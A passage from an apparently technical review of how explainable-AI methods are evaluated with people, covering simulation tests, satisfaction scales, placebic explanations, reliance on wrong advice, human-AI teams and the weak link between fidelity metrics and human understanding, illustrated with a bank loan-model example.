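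Some of the failures are easier to interpret. In one film review that the model had classified as positive, the researchers replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the output became negative. A method called Anchor had explained the original output with the rule that the model will very probably classify a review as positive if it contains "bittersweet". Participants could not apply this rule to a review without the word. With all the methods combined, only 7 of 13 answers were right. The loan letter that mentions only a payslip has the same weakness, because it gives a sufficient condition for approval without indicating whether that condition is necessary.

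People can also pass simulation tests without knowing what the model is for. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) designed a questionnaire about a neural network that identifies students who try to "game" a teaching program instead of learning. Participants see a grid of coloured squares that represents a student's actions and check whether it contains any of the patterns the network detects. They also choose which single change to the grid would alter the output. Somebody could answer correctly by matching squares, without knowing that the grid described a student, so the questionnaire doesn't test everything a teacher would need to understand to help that student.

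### How complexity affects understanding

Simulation tests can also show which features of an explanation make it hard to use. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants treated the rules as the system's actual reasoning, which kept fidelity from affecting the results. They predicted a recommendation, checked one that the system had supposedly made, or worked out whether a recommendation would be right or wrong if a fact about the alien changed.

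Each newly defined concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. An extra line added about one second, and repeating the same terms in more lines had no significant effect. People were faster when the rules spelled out a recurring condition each time than when the condition had its own name, as it would if the bank defined "verified income" once and then used the term in several rules. The difference was about 8 seconds with food and 13 with medicine, and the researchers had expected it to go the other way.

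None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably slowed them down instead. The analysis also included only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because the rest had failed the practice questions. This removed careless participants, but also people who found the rules too hard. The kind of question affected accuracy more, with participants less accurate on questions about changed facts than on plain predictions. A team that used only plain predictions could therefore overestimate how well people understood the rules.

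An explanation can include more detail without becoming harder to use if people can control when they see it. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries of a model's training data with longer explanations. Showing all the detail at once did not consistently help people criticize the system better than a summary did. Participants who could open the detail step by step took in much more of it and reported about the same mental effort as those who saw summaries. Users still preferred the summaries because they felt more comfortable with them.

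### Stating the rule

An evaluator can also ask people to explain in their own words why the system did something, and mark their answers against the known algorithm. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) did this in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* with a music recommender they had built. The recommender first found artists popular with listeners of similar taste, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had chosen each song.

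The researchers varied soundness and completeness, the two parts into which Markus and colleagues divide fidelity. The most sound explanations described the actual 100 trees, while the least sound replaced them with a single rule about one feature. The most complete explanations included an overview of the whole process and all 15 similar listeners, while the least complete left out the overview and showed only five listeners. The researchers marked each statement as correct or incorrect, subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

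| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | three of the four highest scores |
| medium | medium | mostly among the lowest scores |
| high | low | among the lowest scores |
| low | high | second-highest average, but least trust in the explanations |

Kulesza and colleagues expected the medium explanations to do best, as a compromise between detail and simplicity. They conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, and that designers who have to simplify should give up some soundness first. The evidence for this advice is weak, because each group had only four or five people. The scoring also favours talkative participants, since ten correct remarks score higher than one precise statement of the rule. Even with stronger evidence, the advice would be risky for a lender, because a refusal notice has to be accurate.

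The researchers suspect that the description of the 100 trees distracted people from the rest of the explanation. Participants who received it looked at the overview about half as often as those in the low-soundness group. But one of the two groups with the full description did not receive the overview, which could account for the difference.

Open questions can reveal mistaken beliefs that a prediction test would miss. Every participant at some point thought the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One woman had read the complete list of song features several times and still asked whether the computer considered the lyrics. She could have predicted many recommendations correctly while believing that it did.

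### Spotting likely errors

In failure prediction, participants predict when the model will be wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' game. This takes knowledge of the world as well as of the model. For example, to predict a wrongful refusal, a loan officer has to know both that the model will refuse the applicant and that the applicant would probably have repaid.

Overall accuracy is a poor score for this test because most models are usually right. Suppose a model makes 10 bad decisions in 100. One officer flags 12 decisions, six of them bad, so she judges 90 of the 100 correctly. A colleague who never flags anything also judges 90 correctly. The evaluator should report the share of bad decisions caught, which is 60% for the first officer and zero for the second, along with the number of false alarms.

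Another approach is to ask people which of several models they would choose. Speith and colleagues cite an evaluation of LIME in which participants compared classifiers that used different strategies. The classifiers were equally accurate, so participants had to judge from the explanations which strategy was sounder.

### Rating scales

A questionnaire is quicker and cheaper than any of these tests. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used one, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Users rate how much they agree that they understand the explanation, that it has enough detail and seems complete, and that it helps them judge when to trust the system. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand, and they recommend testing what users actually know separately. An evaluator who reports the scale as proof of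 understanding is therefore misusing it.

There is limited evidence that the scale measures even satisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. On an index of agreement from −1 to 1, the average was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among people with doctorates, below the 0.50 threshold the paper cites. The team dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many found it confusing. All the remaining statements are favourable, so someone who tends to agree with everything will seem satisfied. Answers to the statements were closely related (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.86), but this shows only that the statements measure something in common.

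The team then checked whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers from its own institute rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but not significant at the usual 5% level, with a reported p-value below 0.08. The reported test statistic, 0.455, doesn't fit that p-value, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point may be in the wrong place. The bad explanations contained errors, but they were also sparse and included irrelevant details, so the test can't show whether a detailed, well-written but false explanation would score low.

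Hase and Bansal directly tested whether explanations that people rate highly also help them predict a system's output. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", then predicted the output for an edited input. On film reviews, they estimate that raising the rating from 4 to 5 changed the chance of a correct prediction by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which is consistent with either no link or a modest one.

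*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that performance correlated with a combined score from survey questions about transparency, usability and how well people could simulate the system. This correlation could have more than one cause, because people who do well at a task may credit the explanations for it.

### Placebic explanations

A placebic explanation looks like a reason but contains no information about the decision. The term comes from experiments by Langer and colleagues in the 1970s, in which people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier when the stranger gave the reason "because I have to make copies". A bank could similarly tell an applicant, "We considered your income and credit history and found that you did not qualify."

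*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) followed its chess study with an experiment on Social Security, the American state pension. Participants read about imaginary people and chose the age at which each should start claiming benefits to get the most money over a lifetime. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but fewer of them. An online calculator supplied the correct ages, so participants were in effect trying to predict its output.

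The researchers recruited 189 adults online and divided them into three groups of 63. Everyone answered ten practice scenarios and saw the correct age after each answer. One group received nothing more, and another received placebic explanations, for example that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person. The third received what the researchers call actionable explanations, which give a reason that people can apply elsewhere, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new scenarios without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

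| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| placebic explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| actionable explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group. Its advantage over the group without explanations was not quite significant (p = 0.073), but it earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that placebic explanations were equivalent to no explanations, because the difference in error between those two groups was reliably less than half a year. That margin is wide, since the actionable group beat the group without explanations by only 0.35 years.

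The two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the difference in what they had learned. The researchers could not establish whether the groups differed or were equivalent in how much they said the explanations had helped them understand.

Participants who made smaller errors rated the practice session higher and the explanations as more helpful, whichever group they were in. They had seen their results before giving these ratings, so they may partly have been rating their own success. The same effect could produce the kind of correlation between ratings and performance that the 2022 survey found.

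Placebic explanations are a stricter comparison than no explanation because they isolate the effect of the content. If people do better with an explanation than without one, the reason it gives may have helped, or the extra text may have made them slow down and think. A placebic group also gets extra text but no informative reason, so a difference between the groups is better evidence that the reason itself helped. This advantage depends on the texts being similar in length and style.

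Placebic explanations can be easier to beat than no explanation, even though they are the stricter comparison. In the pension experiment, the placebic group did slightly worse than the group without explanations, perhaps because reading empty text used up some of the 7.5 minutes allowed for practice. A team that compared its explanations only with placebic ones could therefore overestimate how much they improve on showing nothing. The team needs both comparisons, because the placebic group shows whether the content helps and the group without explanations shows whether adding the explanation is worthwhile.

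The pension experiment also tested people who were almost all new to the subject. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) found that researchers commonly recruit people from online panels in place of the intended users. Experienced loan officers might notice that a placebic explanation gives no information and already know the rule that a good explanation would teach a beginner.

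## Usefulness: whether people do their task better

A loan officer who has learned to predict the bank's model may still make the same lending decisions as before, so a test of usefulness has to measure how well users do their real task. To be testable, a claim about usefulness has to include a specific user, task and comparison condition. "Attribution charts are useful" is too vague, but an experiment could test whether loan officers overrule more wrong refusals when they see an attribution chart than when they see only the model's recommendation.

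Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues argue in *XALIGN* (2026) that usefulness depends on who receives an explanation. Participants therefore need to resemble the intended users. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues excluded 18 papers from *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) because the participants had no relevant knowledge. For example, people without medical training worked on breast cancer cases.

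### What to measure for each user

At least three people might want an explanation of the loan model, and each needs a different test.

| User | Task | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| loan officer reviewing the model's advice | approve or refuse applications | correct decisions, time taken, wrong advice followed, right advice rejected |
| refused applicant | get a loan later | share who succeed, and what it costs them |
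| developer | find what is wrong with the model | faults found, false alarms, time taken |

An explanation can affect an officer's speed without improving her accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive explanations from a language model did not improve average accuracy but made decision times longer and more variable.

For a refused applicant, the outcome comes months later. A bank could compare two versions of its refusal letter by sending each to 100 applicants, chosen at random. The evaluator should count everyone who received a letter, not just those who reapply. Suppose 20 people who got the first letter reapply and the bank approves 15, while 60 who got the second reapply and the bank approves 36. The second letter led to more loans, even though the first had a higher approval rate among people who reapplied (75% against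 60%). The bank should also check that the new borrowers repay, since people could learn from a letter how to meet the model's criteria without becoming better able to afford a loan.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. People can fail at either, so an evaluator needs two rates:

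wrong advice followed = wrong recommendations that users follow ÷ all wrong recommendations

right advice rejected = right recommendations that users overrule ÷ all right recommendations

Average accuracy can hide large changes in both. Suppose officers decide on 100 old applications, and the model's advice is right for 80 of them.

| | Advice alone | Advice plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| right advice rejected | 12 of 80 (15%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
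| wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| correct decisions | 68 + 12 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The explanation made officers follow the advice more often. They rejected less good advice, but they also accepted twice as much bad advice. Accuracy is 80% in both conditions, so a reader who saw only this figure would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

The result also depends on how often the model is wrong in the test. With the same two rates, the explanation would raise accuracy from about 84% to 91% if the model were right on 95 of 100 applications, but lower it from 75% to 65% if the model were right on only 60. An evaluator could make the same explanation look helpful or harmful by choosing different cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme example because its participants saw only correct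 advice. The study could not measure whether the explanations would also have led people to follow wrong advice, a limitation noted in the paper.

When a task has more than two possible answers, a user who overrules a wrong answer from the system may replace it with another wrong one. Agreement with the system is weak evidence of reliance, since the user may have reached the same answer alone. Asking users for an answer before showing them the system's advice solves this problem, but they may then be reluctant to change their minds.

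### Three comparison conditions

In most experiments on usefulness, people work with no AI, with the AI's advice alone, or with its advice plus an explanation.

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| no AI against advice alone | the effect of the advice |
| no AI against advice plus explanation | the combined effect of both |
| advice alone against advice plus explanation | the effect of adding the explanation |

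Only a comparison between seeing the AI's answer alone and seeing it with an explanation isolates the explanation's effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students solve visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. Each student chose an answer, could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the AI's answer, then slipped to 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Comparing only the first and last stages would have shown a gain of nearly 12 points and made the explanation seem partly responsible, when the whole gain came from the AI's answer.

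Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks where people choose between set options. People performed 0.52 standard deviations better with AI advice and explanations than without AI, a moderate effect. They performed 0.09 standard deviations better with advice and explanations than with advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

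Even that small advantage may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for its risk of bias, for example from unclear randomization or from leaving out many participants. The advantage over advice alone was 0.28 in high-risk studies but only 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These averages do not rule out larger effects in particular tasks.

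"Advice alone" also varied between studies. In some, people saw only a recommendation, while in others they also saw how confident the AI was, and Haag had to treat these as one condition. An explanation that helps more than a bare recommendation may do no better than a placebic explanation or a confidence score, which is easier to provide.

### Teams of people and AI

A useful explanation might also help people and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier studies had rarely tested this fairly, because the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified deceptive hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. When the AI is that much more accurate, any explanation that makes people follow its advice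 more often will raise their accuracy, but the most accurate option is to use the AI alone.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Explanations for the reviews were highlighted words or phrases, and those for the LSAT were short arguments written by an expert. Participants earned more for correct answers and learned after each case whether they had been right.

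On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when the AI showed its confidence score, and 88% when it also highlighted the words that supported its answer. Teams scored higher than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but no kind of explanation was significantly better than showing confidence alone. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's top answer tended to help when the answer was right and harm when it was wrong, much as in the table of loan decisions above.

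For book reviews, by contrast, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less. Consistent with this, 30% of participants who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered LSAT questions.

The researchers also designed an explanation to discourage blind agreement. When the AI was unsure, the explanation gave reasons for the AI's top two choices instead of only the first. People then agreed less often with uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. People who doubt the AI still have to find the right answer, and a warning shown only when the AI is unsure can't alert them to its confident mistakes.

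The tasks were short and little was at stake, so the results may not apply to experts making serious decisions. Accuracy was also the only objective measure of performance. Some participants said the highlights helped them read faster, and an explanation that saved time without lowering accuracy would still be useful.

### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations keep professionals from being misled by a model with a known fault. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without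 AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, received explanations with the predictions.

| Condition | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| standard model, advice alone | +2.9 |
| standard model, advice plus explanation | +4.4 |
| biased model, advice alone | −11.3 |
| biased model, advice plus explanation | −9.1 |

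With the biased model, the explanation reduced the damage by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so it may have helped a little or not at all. It is very unlikely to have undone all the damage, which would have required a gain of about 11 points.

The explanations were heatmaps, which contained evidence of the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. A clinician would have had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realize that bone is little help in diagnosing pneumonia, and then discount the advice. Each clinician also saw only three cases from the biased model, so they had little opportunity to spot a pattern.

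Other clinical studies have mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with AI advice and 88.5% with both the advice and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

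### Finding faults in a model

A developer usually wants to find a fault like the age bias before any clinician uses the model, and can examine many cases to do so. Bansal and colleagues mention one success, in which medical experts studied a global explanation of a readable model for pneumonia. They came to suspect that the model had wrongly learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. With heatmaps, they would have had to piece this pattern together patient by patient.

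However, this is a single case without a comparison group. Bansal and colleagues also cite research in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues built a tool that shows a model's rules next to the results of three attribution methods, so that experts can look into contradictions. Three specialists said it helped them identify influential features and avoid trusting predictions too much, but three opinions can't establish how many faults developers would find by using it.

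Experiments with developers appear to be rare. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found none aimed at the people who design machine-learning algorithms, although explanation methods such as LIME suit developers better than the public.

A bank could run such an experiment by training twenty loan models and planting a fault in ten of them, such as a reliance on postcodes. Some developers would receive only the usual accuracy figures, and others would also receive explanations. The evaluator would count how many of the ten faulty models each group identified and how many of the ten sound ones it wrongly called faulty, since a developer who called every model faulty would catch all ten. The developers should not know in advance what the fault might be. If they suspected postcodes, they could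 find the fault without explanations by changing an applicant's postcode and checking whether the score changed.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

Some experiments have found that explanations help people resist wrong advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people online whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Participants saw no AI advice, advice alone, or advice along with the words that had most influenced it. At least three people judged each sentence in each condition, and the majority decided the answer.

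Explanations raised the odds of a correct answer by about 54%, after allowing for whether the AI was right. The benefit was largest for sentences that the group without AI had misjudged. When the AI was right about these, accuracy rose from 76.4% with advice alone to 88.9% with explanations. When the AI was also wrong, accuracy rose from 25% to 50%, so people followed the wrong advice less often. Genc and colleagues noticed that some explanations of wrong advice named words with no obvious connection to the diagnosis, such as "left" or "canal", which may have prompted people to think again.

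The paper also concludes that explanations work better when the AI is confident, but in its own analysis their effect was large and significant when the AI's confidence was low, and close to zero when it was high. That result would make sense if explanations mainly help in doubtful cases.

Cohen and colleagues found an even larger benefit on LSAT questions. They gave 80 students ten questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right six times out of ten.

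| LSAT condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| advice alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| advice plus the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| advice plus an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

People who saw the AI's own explanations made fewer of both reliance errors and were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. But each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting wrong advice, so one is probably a copying error. The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with 100 students, those who read the AI's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group with AI advice, although the differences between groups were not significant.

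Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal question better than a visual one. Readers can compare each step of an argument with the text of an LSAT question, but they first have to turn a description of shapes back into a picture. An explanation can help in this way regardless of its fidelity, because people can check an argument whether or not the model used it.

The kind of explanation and the user's experience may matter too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which causal explanations helped people recognize when the AI was wrong, and other research in which non-experts were more likely to rely too much on the AI.

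People may also need a chance to learn when the AI fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies and compared each human–AI team with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. When they also learned the correct answer after each case, teams did better than that partner by 0.30 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range included zero.

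None of the 74 studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Comparing a team with the better of the human and the AI alone also does not isolate the explanation's effect. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their teams beat both the human and the AI alone, but teams shown explanations did no better than teams shown only the AI's confidence score. Lenders would have trouble providing such feedback. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

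### Why more trust is a poor goal

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that most papers focus on understanding, trust and performance. Trust in an accurate model is useful to a company, because officers who distrust the model will ignore its advice. But trust makes people more likely to follow wrong advice as well as right advice. If the loan model is reliable for employees and poor for the self-employed, an explanation that makes officers trust it more for everyone will lead to more bad decisions about the self-employed.

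Trust is therefore a good goal only if it matches the system's reliability. An evaluator can check this by asking officers how much they trust each recommendation and comparing the ratings for right and wrong ones. Suppose that half of the recommendations are right, and that officers' trust averages 6 out of 10 for the right ones and 4 for the wrong ones. One explanation raises these ratings to 7 and 6, and another changes them to 6 and 2. The first explanation raises average trust from 5 to 6.5 but makes officers worse at telling good advice from bad, while the second lowers average trust to 4 but makes them better at it. In some of the studies covered by *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, clinicians trusted the AI less after it had explained incorrect advice, which the review rightly counts as desirable.

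*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* surveyed people and found that their trust in an AI system correlated more strongly with how accurate they believed it to be than with how well they felt they understood it. Because all the answers were self-reported, the survey could not show whether the trusted systems were accurate. Experiments disagree about whether explanations raise trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviewed 20 papers on explainability. Several reported more trust and reliance, while others found that trust did not increase, that people worked more slowly, or that the work took more mental effort.

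People's confidence in their own decisions needs the same check. In the three-stage visual-puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues found that students' average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation, although their accuracy did not improve. In a study of physicians described by Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, explanations from a language model did not significantly improve diagnoses, but the physicians' confidence corresponded more closely to whether they were right. This closer match could be useful in a hospital where unsure physicians ask a colleague for a second opinion, but an evaluator would have to include the second opinion in the test to find out.

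## Whether a good result in one layer predicts the next

A fidelity test can predict the result of a study with working loan officers only if more faithful explanations help people understand the model better, and that understanding leads to better decisions. Teams hope the prediction holds because the test is cheaper than the study.

### Setting fidelity at exact levels

Testing whether fidelity affects understanding requires changing an explanation's fidelity while holding everything else constant. This is hard with a real explainer because nobody knows exactly how faithful its explanations are. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing both the AI and its explanations.

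Each curve had 200 points and wandered up and down at random, with a peak or a valley 30 points wide added somewhere along it. The imaginary AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and those with an added valley in Class B. Because the random wandering produced bumps of similar size, people could not easily tell which bump determined the class. The explanation was a heatmap that coloured the part of the curve the decision was based on. It showed people where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that the shape there mattered.

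In the most faithful version, the coloured area matched the added bump. In the other versions, the researchers slid the colour left or right, so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the bump. Each of the 200 participants saw one version. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves and learned after each one whether they were right, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of .500.

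| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Large losses of fidelity clearly reduced accuracy. Compared with the fully correct heatmaps, accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap and 16.5 points lower at 55%. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 10 points between 70% and 55%, which would mean two more errors in 20 curves. They take this as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%.

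A simpler explanation for the flat part is that people were already close to guessing at 70% overlap, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy had dropped by 6.6 points from 100% to 85% overlap and by 8.1 points in the next step. A steady decline that stops at the level of guessing would look much the same as a threshold.

The result for the drop in fidelity from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so a small loss of fidelity might lead people to make three extra errors in 20, or none. Baer and colleagues think real explainers could plausibly differ in fidelity by about this much, so the experiment doesn't settle the kind of comparison that developers often need to make.

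The averages also obscure large differences between participants. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the test curves right. The other 28 scored lower, and many of them stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right. Lower fidelity therefore reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

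Some people predicted well without being able to name the rule. Of the 23 good predictors who saw fully correct heatmaps, 12 mentioned peaks or valleys when asked what the AI used, nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to react to the shape under the colour without being able to describe it. The reverse also occurred at 85% overlap, where nine of the 17 people who named the right rule scored below 80%. Short written answers are hard to mark, and the two markers initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. Still, a bank whose staff have to explain decisions to customers should not assume that staff who can predict the model's decisions can also describe how it makes them.

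People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to whether they could predict the AI. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, almost nobody could predict it, but 40% and 37%, respectively, still agreed. These ratings correlated weakly to moderately with people's accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly not at all otherwise.

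This is the best available evidence that fidelity affects understanding, but the experiment used only one simple rule and one kind of explanation. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment didn't test whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The level of fidelity also stayed the same for each participant throughout. People who had learned the rule from accurate heatmaps might have coped better with inaccurate ones later.

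### Comparing explainers that already exist

Other researchers have scored real explainers with computational metrics and checked whether people did better with the higher-scoring ones. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) collected data from 1,150 people online and kept the data from about 240 of them for each of three image tasks. Participants studied images along with a model's outputs and heatmaps from one of six explainers, then predicted the model's outputs for new images without heatmaps. The paper calls this a measure of "usefulness", although it tests understandability.

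One model told huskies from wolves by the background of the photo. After three rounds of study, people who had seen GradCAM heatmaps correctly predicted its output 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without explanations. Different explainers worked best for another model, which sorted leaves into two plant families. Plain gradients, which were among the least helpful explanations for huskies, were among the most helpful for leaves. No explainer helped on a third task, in which a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

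Colin and colleagues measured fidelity with the deletion metric and found no sign that better scores went with better predictions by people; if anything, the relationship was slightly negative. They suggest that heatmaps fail when people need to know which features the model uses as well as where those features are in the image. A heatmap that marks the snow behind a husky makes the model's rule easy to guess, but one that marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether their size, shape or colour matters. In line with this idea, heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike.

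Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people to judge whether an AI had labelled a photo correctly. The researchers measured the plausibility of heatmaps by their overlap with boxes that people had drawn around the object. The correlations between these scores and participants' accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. The calculation covered only photos that the AI had labelled correctly, so a heatmap that persuaded participants to accept every label would have given them perfect accuracy.

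The same experiment included heatmaps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a photo without using the AI. On everyday objects, people with these heatmaps were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% with GradCAM and 72.4% with only the AI's confidence score. Three similar training images raised accuracy to 76.1%. But on dog breeds, people did worse with similar images than with the confidence score alone (57.2% compared with 61.7%).

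In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues compared metrics, abilities and ratings in one experiment. Each of 166 information technology graduates saw heatmaps from one of three explainers for the same image classifier. For each of 12 classes, participants estimated the share of images the classifier would label correctly, then predicted which of six further images it would get right.

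| Explainer | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.127 | 0.901 | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.069 | 0.850 | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 0.128 | 0.874 | 21.3 points | 40% |

Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics, including deletion, but people estimated the classifier's accuracy best with GradCAM. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three methods. Guided Backpropagation had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, so its high scores here may be due more to how the metrics work than to its fidelity.

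Kares and colleagues also looked for links between scores and participants' abilities within each explainer, and in many of the links they found, better scores went with worse abilities. For LIME, heatmaps with better deletion scores went with better estimates of accuracy, but those with better insertion scores went with worse estimates. These links are fragile because each is based on only 12 classes. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes, so a few unusual classes could have produced the links.

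None of these studies could isolate fidelity, because switching explainers also changes how detailed, smooth and easy to read the heatmap is. Baer and colleagues make this criticism of all three studies, and add that the explainers often differed little in their scores. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, GradCAM's colours lay on top of the photo, while the outlines from Guided Backpropagation had no photo behind them. People may have done better with GradCAM because they did not have to match two pictures.

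The fidelity metrics also make the results hard to interpret, since a score can change with the replacement value or the image. A weak correlation could mean that fidelity matters little to people, or that the metric didn't measure it. The studies are good evidence against choosing an explainer by its deletion score, but poor evidence that fidelity itself doesn't matter.

### From computed scores to ratings

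Even if metrics cannot predict what people understand, they might predict which explanations people rate highly. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, using 85 counterfactuals for three models, which predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. Each of 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals on five scales, one for whether the model's prediction was accurate and four for whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

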